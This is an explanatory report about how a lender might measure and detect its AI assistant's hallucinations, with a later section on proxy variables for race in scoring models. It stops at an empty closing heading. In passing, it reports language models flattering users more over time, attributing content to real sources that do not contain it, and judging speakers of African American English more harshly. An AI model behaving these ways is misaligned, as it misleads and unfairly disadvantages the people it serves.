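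### Conversations, with and without search

Web search has made short factual questions much easier for models. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a test of short questions on which models without search did poorly. They built HalluHard because longer exchanges remained difficult.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model is instructed to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, the grader picks out claims, looks up the cited works and reads their full text where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is missing or wrong, or if the cited work does not support the claim. Some of these claims may be true, so the hallucination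 rate is not strictly the share of claims that are false.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, average of all four subjects | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, average of all four subjects | 54% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions: wrong or missing reference | 39% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions: content not supported | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, research questions: wrong or missing reference | 28% | 6% |
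| GPT-5.2-thinking, research questions: content not supported | 74% | 52% |

With search, both models usually cited real papers, but often for claims that were not in those papers. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDF files, the format of many papers. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on legal cases, as did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are out of date, but it is still worth testing whether models correctly report what the real sources they cite contain.

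In the three subjects that required citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model receives its own earlier replies in each new prompt. The hallucination rate fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. A lender that tests only opening questions would miss both the rise and the fall.

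### Answers based on supplied documents

The lender's assistant will usually have the relevant contract in front of it, so a closed-book test may overstate its errors. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a supplied document. CodingFleet's May 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard lists 9.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and newer model, so a better model is evidently not always more faithful to its documents.

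A faithful answer can still be false if the document is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of questions correctly in every subject without help. When given outdated documents, it dropped its correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases and 12 of 46 legal ones. The lender should therefore include some outdated fee schedules in its test and grade the replies against the current one.

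Testers can avoid doubts about sources by testing models on invented facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose contents the testers know completely. On a subset chosen for its difficulty, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.5 had 17.1 per cent.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong for the next customer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them.

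On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When a group counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated attempts and all variants, the five models' scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

These failures do not give a hallucination rate, because 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from mistakes in reading images, and Kelly and colleagues built each group around a prompt that at least one of five models had failed in trials. The lender could still use the method, asking each question several times and in several wordings. If the assistant gives the right fee only some of the time, it probably has the information but does not use it consistently.

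### Why invented references can become rare while false answers persist

Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague tested whether well-known faults of language models persist, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026). They chose 50 widely cited behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025 and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, after an average of about 16 months. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but three faults had grown worse, including flattering users.

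This finding is compatible with a hallucination rate of 57 per cent on AA-Omniscience. The retest checked whether the works a model cites exist, while AA-Omniscience tests recall of obscure facts and calculates the rate only from questions the model did not get right. HalluHard found the same difference within single answers, where the references were mostly real but much of the content attributed to them was not. The retest also reused published prompts, and developers may have trained their models on those or similar prompts. Rates could be higher for new prompts or in specialised fields.

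Court filings seem to suggest the opposite. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations.

But the tracker counts cases without recording how often lawyers use AI, so it can't give an error rate. The total can only grow, and it grows faster if more lawyers use AI or if judges and opponents check more citations, even while each model improves. If models invented one citation per thousand answers, a million legal answers would still contain a thousand invented citations. Lawyers may also use older or cheaper models than those in the retest, and the count stops in June, before the newest of those models came out.

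## Detecting hallucinations in live answers

Before release, the lender's staff test the assistant on questions whose answers they know. Once customers are using it, nobody has a list of right answers to check its replies against, so a detector has to rely on other evidence. It can examine the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask the same question several times and compare the replies, examine the model's internal activity, or compare the reply with a trusted document.

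| Check | What it needs | Cost per reply | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gave to its words | Very low | Falsehoods to which the model gave a high probability |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | About ten extra answers | Falsehoods that the model repeats every time |
| Probes on internal states | The model's internal activity and many labelled examples | Very low once trained | Errors unlike those in the examples |
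| Comparison with a source | A reliable document or search engine | Several searches and model calls per claim | Errors in the source, and claims it does not cover |

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

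### Token probabilities

Before a language model picks each token (a word or word fragment), it assigns a probability to every possible one. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities and flags replies with a low average. Others use entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. If the assistant writes "The charge is 2 per cent" after giving "2" a probability of only 0.4, the figure is worth checking.

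Averaging the probabilities across a reply can hide one doubtful figure, because every other word may have had a probability close to 1. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) therefore trained a small neural network to process the probabilities in order, using those of the chosen token and its leading alternatives at each step. It reached an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best method that used only summary statistics for the whole reply. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The network's AUROC was 0.72, which means that if it were given pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be hallucinated in more than a quarter of them.

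Most providers' interfaces return the probabilities that this method needs. For models whose interfaces don't, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which a second, open model calculates the probability of the text. The result measures the second model's uncertainty, though, and the two models may have learned different facts.

A low probability may reflect doubt about wording, such as whether to write "fee" or "charge", rather than doubt about facts, and a statement with a high probability may still be false. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested detectors only on answers that small models had given a probability of at least 95 per cent. The entropy of the models' final layer still helped somewhat to distinguish false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 for one model and 0.73 for another.

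### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. If the replies disagree, at least one must be wrong. The best-known check based on this is semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked each question ten times and grouped two replies together if each implied the other, which a language model can judge. "Early repayment is free" and "You can repay early at no cost" form one group. "There is a charge" and "The charge is 2 per cent" do not, because the first does not imply the second.

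If p is the share of replies in each group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups. Suppose five of the assistant's ten replies give a charge of 2 per cent, three say early repayment is free and two give a charge of 1 per cent:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten replies is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, reached when no two replies agree. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, applied to the entropy before division, the lender would flag the question.

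If all ten replies say that early repayment is free, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the semantic entropy is also zero, so the false answer gets the best possible score and passes the check.

The method needs no labelled examples, and the version that counts replies needs only text, so it works with a hosted model. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording. The grouping step sometimes goes wrong. One model, asked when a satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were correct, but the method grouped them separately and raised a false alarm.

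Longer replies take more work to check, because ten versions of a paragraph may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split each long answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

How often models repeat the same falsehood depends on which errors researchers count. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *The Alignment Paradox* counted only errors that models made with high confidence, and over 68 per cent of those persisted across ten attempts. Comparing repeated answers was almost useless for finding them, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness on questions about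 common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored 0.77 to 0.92.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they acknowledge that it does not help with consistent ones. They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations", but Kim and colleagues use that word to mean almost the opposite: errors that no rewording corrects.

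### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally for each token. To build one, developers collect the model's answers, label the false parts and record the internal numbers at one layer of the model. They then fit weights so that the weighted sum of those numbers is high for false text and low for true text. The probe can then score each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. Models have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which is one reason to expect probes to work.

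In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on one set of factual questions.

| Detector | AUROC | False details caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
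|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small trainable additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details. It also counted a detail as false if the search found too little information, so some details labelled as hallucinations may have been true but obscure. The probes are meant to detect invented details, so they may miss a false connection between real ones, such as "Your 2021 contract has no early repayment charge" when the contract does have one.

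A lender usually cannot read a hosted model's internal numbers, but it may be able to detect hallucinations by passing the answers through a second model that has its own probe. When Obeso and colleagues tested this on one model's answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the second model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a separate observer model. In *CHORD* (2026), by contrast, detectors trained on one model performed little better than chance when applied to another model's internal numbers.

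These findings are compatible, because Obeso and colleagues kept each probe on the model it was trained on and changed only the text it read. *CHORD* moved the detector to a different model, where the same position in the model's internal numbers may not mean the same thing. The lender could therefore run an open model with a probe alongside its hosted assistant, though it would have to process every reply a second time.

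*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the expensive labelling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which also saves most of the computation needed to sample ten answers. But a probe that predicts disagreement between answers will probably also miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

### Comparing each claim with a source

Checking an answer against a source can show that it is wrong, whereas the other checks look for signs that it might be. Usually, a language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search retrieves passages relevant to each claim, and a second model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. If the contract sets a 2 per cent charge for early repayment, the checker can reject "early repayment is free" however confident or consistent the assistant was.

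Checking an answer claim by claim is slow on open-ended subjects. According to Obeso and colleagues, a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls. The lender's task is easier because most questions about fees concern one contract and one fee schedule.

*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on models that answer questions about images, with the image as the source. The detectors had to mark each wrong word. Averaged over five models, the F1 score (out of 100) was about 26 for the best token-probability method, 58 for the best probes and 71 for GPT-6.1-sol, a strong outside model that looked at the image and the answer. GPT-6.1-sol had also helped write the labels, which may have favoured it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had not, scored 69.

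Source checking depends on retrieving the right document. If the checker is given an outdated fee schedule or the terms of another loan, it may approve a false answer or reject a correct one. A claim without support in the documents may be false, or the documents may just omit it. The lender could require support for every statement about money and be more lenient about greetings and general explanations.

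A reply can also mislead when the source supports every claim in it. "You may repay early at any time" might state the contract correctly, but a customer who asked about costs could take it to mean that early repayment is free. To catch this, the checker has to compare the reply with the question as well as with the source.

### Which errors the detectors miss

To learn which falsehoods each method finds, Kim and colleagues divided wrong answers by means of a re-elicitation test, which asks for the same fact again in other ways. The conditions included up to 30 rewordings of the question, several instructions and different settings for randomness, none of which gave the model a hint. The pattern of replies determines the label:

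- Semantic illusion: at least one reply is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no reply is correct, but at least one admits doubt.
- Confabulation: every reply is wrong and none admits doubt.

If the assistant wrongly says that early repayment is free, staff can reword the question, for example by asking what it costs to settle the loan ahead of schedule or what the charge for early settlement is. About ten rewordings are enough for fairly stable labels. More rewordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. Staff need the right answer to assign the labels, so the test can diagnose known errors but can't detect errors in live answers.

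Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the models' errors twice, once without and once with an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The miss rates in the table are averages for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty.

| Label | Share of errors, no invitation | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed, no invitation | Missed, with invitation |
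|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

With the invitation, most confabulations were replaced by expressions of uncertainty, which suggests that adding a single sentence to the assistant's instructions could be worth trying before any detector. The remaining confabulations were harder to find, and the detectors missed about half of them on average. Results varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, and the average applies to only 4 per cent of the errors.

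The seven detectors also gave their highest average suspicion scores to expressed uncertainty, at 0.57 with the invitation, compared with 0.42 for each kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a model that admits doubt is not hallucinating. But the label applies if the model admits doubt under any condition, and the detectors were given only the original question, so some of the answers they flagged may have been confident falsehoods that were worth flagging.

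Among the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model detected confabulations best, and the model's stated confidence detected them worst. Correcting confabulations was even harder than detecting them. Even methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20 per cent, perhaps because that material often didn't contain the missing fact.

Semantic illusions were easier to correct, but choosing the most common answer across rewordings may not be enough. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13 to 17 per cent of the rewordings produced the right answer, so the most common one could easily be false.

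Both models are small, and they had to answer short questions from memory. Larger models, or models that can consult documents, may make a different mix of errors.

### Why earlier scores were too high

Many published detectors looked better than they were because researchers graded the answers badly. To decide which answers were false, they often used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common practice of marking an answer false if its ROUGE score is below 0.3.

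Suppose the reference answer is "2 per cent" and the assistant replies, "If you repay early, the contract provides for a charge of 2 per cent of the remaining balance." The reply contains all three reference words, but it is 18 words long, so it scores about 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. A detector that merely flagged long answers would be marked correct here.

When a language model graded the answers by meaning instead, most detection methods scored lower on Mistral 7B. Perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, dropped the most, with its AUROC on one set of questions falling from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9 per cent because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but the fall from the original score is about 31 per cent. Semantic entropy was more stable, with its average AUROC going from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and from about 0.75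 to about 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B.

*The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of answer length performed about as well as some elaborate detectors. A lender considering a commercial detector should therefore ask how the vendor graded the test answers, and compare the detector with a rule that flags long replies. The paper's own grading is also flawed, because it counts refusals as hallucinations.

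### New subjects and languages

A detector that works on trivia questions may not work on questions about loans. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on the activity of individual units inside five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on new questions from the subject used for training, but 0.563 on five other subjects, which is close to guessing. The test was severe because its subjects included moral judgement and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is a different kind of mistake from a wrong date. When Obeso and colleagues moved from general factual questions to medical ones, their probes' scores did not fall.

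Results across languages are also mixed. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors trained and tested in the same language often lost much less accuracy than the models did. One model, for example, gave the correct capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but false answers in Hindi and Bengali. Detectors trained only on English did poorly in other languages, though adding examples in the target language reduced the gap. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, also found that detectors scored lower for all six models tested when they were trained in English and used in Arabic, or the reverse.

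*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in answers to Arabic questions. The best entries reached an AUROC of about 0.77, both on new questions and on answers from unseen models. The rules excluded search and large models, so a detector that uses them could do better. The lender's safest course is to label a few hundred of its own customers' questions in each language it serves and test the detector on those.

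### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when false answers are rare. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 5 per cent are false. A detector with a recall of 80 per cent flags 400 of the 500 false answers. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 9,500 correct answers, 950 of its 1,350 flags are false alarms.

| | False answers | Correct answers | Total |
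|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged answers, or about 30 per cent, are false. Correct answers outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the correct answers produces more alarms than catching a large share of the false ones. If the assistant improved until only 1 per cent of its answers were false, the same detector would flag 1,070 answers, of which 80, or about 7 per cent, would be false.

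Research papers rarely show this problem, because their test sets contain many more errors. In the collection Shapiro and colleagues used, roughly 30 to 95 per cent of answers were false, depending on the task. If half the answers were false, 89 per cent of this detector's alarms would be right. A vendor's figure for the share of correct alarms therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the share of test answers that were false.

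### Choosing a threshold

As with the scoring model, moving the detector's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, here missed false answers and false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold, which flags fewer answers, gives a recall of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that each review costs $2, that reviewers always recognise a false answer, and that a false answer costs $50 if it reaches a customer.

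| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 1,350 | 440 |
| Flagged answers that are false | 400 (30%) | 250 (57%) |
| False answers missed | 100 | 250 |
| Cost of reviews | $2,700 | $880 |
| Cost of missed falsehoods | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| Total cost | $7,700 | $13,380 |

The looser threshold is much cheaper here, even though most of its alarms are false. The stricter one would be cheaper only if a review cost more than about $8.

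Another way to save reviewers' time is to run a detector that needs little compute first and check only the flagged answers against a source. If the source check catches 80 per cent of false answers and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of correct ones, it will reduce the 1,350 flagged answers to 472, of which 320 are false, but let 80 more false answers through. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which may be optimistic if both fail on the same unusual contracts.

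Reviewers should see the relevant contract passage next to the flagged sentence, so they can check the claim against the contract rather than judge how plausible it sounds. When seven alarms in ten are false, reviewers may get used to approving answers without looking closely. The lender can test for this by adding known falsehoods to the queue.

Staff should also check a random sample of the answers that the detector passes, as with the automatic grader before release. In the example above, about 1.2 per cent of unflagged answers are false, so a sample of 300 would contain only about three or four false ones. The lender would need to combine several months of samples to get a reliable estimate.

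### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response is to withhold the answer and have the assistant say that it does not know, but this can also block correct answers. Obeso and colleagues stopped a model whenever their probe's score for a token passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers. They judged the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

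For a question about a fee, it is better to look up the contract and answer again from the relevant clause, preferably quoting it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a similar approach in medicine, where the model answers from approved sources and can refuse if they contain no evidence.

Adjusting the model's internal activity is not a dependable alternative. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to find the internal direction associated with hallucination in seven small models, but pushing the models' activity along it did not correct the hallucinations in any of them. The study also found that a probe can flag a possible hallucination before the model writes its first word. The lender could use this warning to fetch the contract before the assistant replies, so the customer never sees the doubtful answer.

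If the contract doesn't settle the question, the assistant can pass it to staff and tell the customer when to expect a reply. Showing the doubtful answer with a warning is quicker, but customers may act on it anyway, so the lender should do this only when a mistake would do little harm.

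## How proxy variables bring protected attributes into a model

The lender removed race from its scoring model's inputs, but postcode and other inputs still carry information about race. For a linear model, a short derivation shows how much of race's influence remains.

### What one postcode reveals

Suppose 1,000 applicants are split equally between groups A and B, and each lives in one of two postcodes. In group A, 80 per cent live in postcode X, compared with 20 per cent in group B.

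| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode X | 400 | 100 |
| Postcode Y | 100 | 400 |

Someone who knows only the applicants' postcodes can guess that everyone in X belongs to group A and everyone in Y to group B, and will be right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants.

Now suppose that the risk of default depends on both the postcode and the group:

default = c + β × postcode + γ × group + error

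Here "postcode" is 1 for X and 0 for Y, and "group" is 1 for A and 0 for B. The number β is the effect of the postcode among people in the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people in the same postcode. The error is unrelated to postcode or group.

Group membership also has a part that the postcode predicts and a part that it doesn't:

group = d + δ × postcode + remainder

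The slope δ is the share of X's residents who belong to group A minus the share of Y's residents who do, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The remainder has no correlation with the postcode. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

default = (c + γd) + (β + γδ) × postcode + (γ × remainder + error)

Because nothing in the last bracket correlates with the postcode, a linear model fitted without the group will give the postcode a coefficient of β + γδ instead of β. Deleting the group moves part of its effect into the postcode's coefficient. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote the economists Pope and Sydnor, who call this "classic omitted variable bias".

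Suppose the postcode itself makes no difference (β = 0), but members of group A default 5 percentage points more often (γ = 0.05), perhaps because they have smaller savings, which the form doesn't ask about. The postcode's coefficient is then 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the model adds 3 points to the estimated risk of everyone in postcode X, including the 100 members of group B who live there. This raises the average estimate by 2.4 points for group A and 0.6 points for group B. The groups' average estimates therefore differ by 1.8 points, compared with the actual gap of 5 points.

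When a protected attribute is deleted, the share of the gap between groups that survives equals R², the proportion of the variation in group membership that the remaining inputs account for in a linear model. If one input remains and its correlation with group membership is 0.6, 36 per cent of the gap survives. Adding inputs can raise R² but can't lower it, so a lender that deletes race and adds twenty other inputs may recover most of the gap it meant to remove.

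Deleting the attribute leaves the postcode's coefficient unchanged only if γ or δ is zero, meaning that the attribute adds nothing to the prediction or that the postcode carries no information about the attribute. A small coefficient on the postcode does not by itself rule out a proxy effect. If living in X lowered the risk by 3 points, that would cancel the effect the postcode picks up from the attribute, and the postcode would seem irrelevant.

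The equations also suggest a remedy. The lender can include the group when it fits the model, so that the postcode's coefficient is β, and then score all applicants as if they belonged to the same group. Prince and Schwarcz propose controlling for the attribute in this way as one solution. But fitting such a model requires data on past borrowers' race, which the lender may not have.

### Many weak clues

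A model can also identify a group without any single strong clue. Suppose the lender has ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they have a store card, and each is true of 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Each "yes" is then 1.5 times as likely for a member of group A. If the facts are independent within each group, the ratios multiply:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

Because the groups are equal in size, the odds that an applicant with ten "yes" answers belongs to group A are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent.

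Only about six in every 1,000 members of group A have all ten clues. For most people the clues conflict, and guessing the group that most of the clues point to is right about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one clue. A hundred clues of the same strength would raise this to about 98 per cent. Real inputs overlap, so a hundred of them give less information than a hundred independent ones, but a lender that buys records of people's purchases and browsing could have thousands.

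Some combinations of features help predict a protected attribute even when the individual features do not. In the next example, half of each group rents, and half of each group has lived at the same address for more than five years.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents, more than five years at the address | 40% | 10% |
| Owns, five years or less | 40% | 10% |
| Rents, five years or less | 10% | 40% |
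| Owns, more than five years | 10% | 40% |

Neither input alone helps to guess an applicant's race, but together they allow a correct guess 80 per cent of the time. Staff who compared each input with race separately would therefore find no link. A decision tree can use the combined pattern because it divides applicants by one input and then divides each branch by the other, whereas a linear model that adds a separate weight for each input can't.

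A model can use such a combination even if nobody suspects it. Prince and Schwarcz point out that an analyst building a traditional statistical model starts with an idea of which inputs matter, while a machine-learning algorithm tries many combinations and keeps those that predict the outcome. Even the algorithm's developers may be unable to explain why a particular combination works.

### Where the correlations come from

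Postcode is linked to race because of residential segregation, which lenders have deliberately exploited. After American laws of the mid-twentieth century banned racial discrimination in finance, many banks and insurers refused to serve areas where most residents were African American, a practice known as redlining. Studies cited by Prince and Schwarcz found that redlining did not accurately reflect the risk in those areas.

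Past discrimination can also leave traces in a person's records. Someone whom banks refused to lend to for years will have a short credit history, which a model may treat as a sign of risk. Other correlations are biological, such as the one between sex and height, or arithmetic, because an applicant with thirty years in the same job can't be 25.

Differences in measurement are harder to notice because the input seems to mean the same thing for everyone. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, so the same reading can correspond to different oxygen levels in patients of different races.

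Deleting race from a model can hurt the group it was meant to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a medical risk score that used family history, which health records captured less completely for Black participants. A blank entry was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for them, but a model without race has to treat every blank alike. That model underestimated Black participants' risk, and they made up 66.1 per cent of the people in the top half of predicted risk, compared with 74.4 per cent when the model included race. If high scores give access to screening, fewer of the Black participants who needed it would have received it under the model without race.

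### When the attribute itself predicts the outcome

Prince and Schwarcz define "proxy discrimination" more narrowly than many writers. A practice that harms one group more than another counts as proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected attribute. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race in this sense, even if most of those who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that took race into account.

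Their central argument is that this kind of discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of an attribute that predicts the outcome better than any permitted data can. In the linear model, γ then stays nonzero whatever else the lender includes. The fitting procedure gives weight to any input related to the attribute because this improves the prediction. If developers delete the most obvious proxy, the model puts more weight on others. A model without genetic test results or family history could use television viewing, spending or location data instead.

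The strength of this tendency depends on why the attribute predicts the outcome.

| Link between attribute and outcome | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease | Makes the proxies more accurate |
| Opaque (the attribute stands in for something nobody can yet measure well) | Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men | Makes the proxies more accurate, unless someone finds a way to measure the cause, such as sensors in cars |
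| Indirect (the attribute stands in for something measurable that the data omit) | Sex stands in for height in a job that suits tall people | Removes the need for a proxy if the data include height |

Proxy variables make some anti-discrimination laws more vulnerable than others. American health insurers may not use genetic information or pre-existing conditions to set prices, although both predict medical costs. Such laws aim to protect people from higher prices even when the predictions are accurate. A model that predicts the same costs from shopping habits defeats that aim.

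Prince and Schwarcz deduce their argument from how algorithms fit data and do not measure how often deployed models behave this way. The outcome they call "inevitable" also depends on the data containing adequate proxies and the model being able to use them. The three types are hard to separate in practice. Sex, for example, predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through measurable habits such as smoking, and partly through social roles that are hard to quantify. Prince and Schwarcz also discuss credit scores in car insurance, which critics regard as a proxy for race or income. Much of the available evidence suggests that the scores predict claims because they reflect how careful policyholders are, although using them still disadvantages groups with lower scores.

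Race probably predicts default through circumstances such as income, savings and job security, some of which the lender could measure. Asking about savings might bring γ close to zero and remove the postcode's usefulness as a proxy. Approval rates could still differ between the groups, because their savings may differ.

### Data without a column to delete

The lender can at least delete the race column from its application data, but images and text have no such column. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from medical scans. On chest X-rays, the models reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, although radiologists are not known to be able to tell race from such images. Obvious explanations accounted for little of this, since body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of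 0.55 and the distribution of diseases 0.61.

Gichoya and colleagues trained the models specifically to recognise race, so the result shows that scans contain information about race, but it doesn't show that a model trained to find pneumonia uses that information. Still, a hospital can't assume that its diagnostic model makes no use of race just because nobody entered race as an input.

Writing can reveal race through dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning the writers' race. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions. According to a review of this research in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models'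 descriptions were more positive when prompts named African Americans explicitly. The contrast was especially strong in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training may have changed how the models respond to a group's name but not how they respond to its dialect. Similarly, deleting the race column from a dataset leaves the postcode, which can still indicate race.

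Later research has found possible causes at two stages of training. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and in the English of mainstream white speakers. The models' scores agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often for the African American Language texts, and these texts often scored lower than their counterparts.

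In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) report that the problem persists. They asked models to associate stereotypical traits with tweets that had the same intent but were in different dialects. The bias was larger when the models saw both tweets together, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. This last result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that naming a race produced favourable descriptions. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about the names of racial groups but not dialects.

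Kondapally and colleagues also trained models further to treat matched tweets alike. This reduced the average disparity for some traits when the models judged one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side. The difference matters to the lender if its assistant ranks customers' complaints, because ranking compares different people's writing.

### When the target is the proxy

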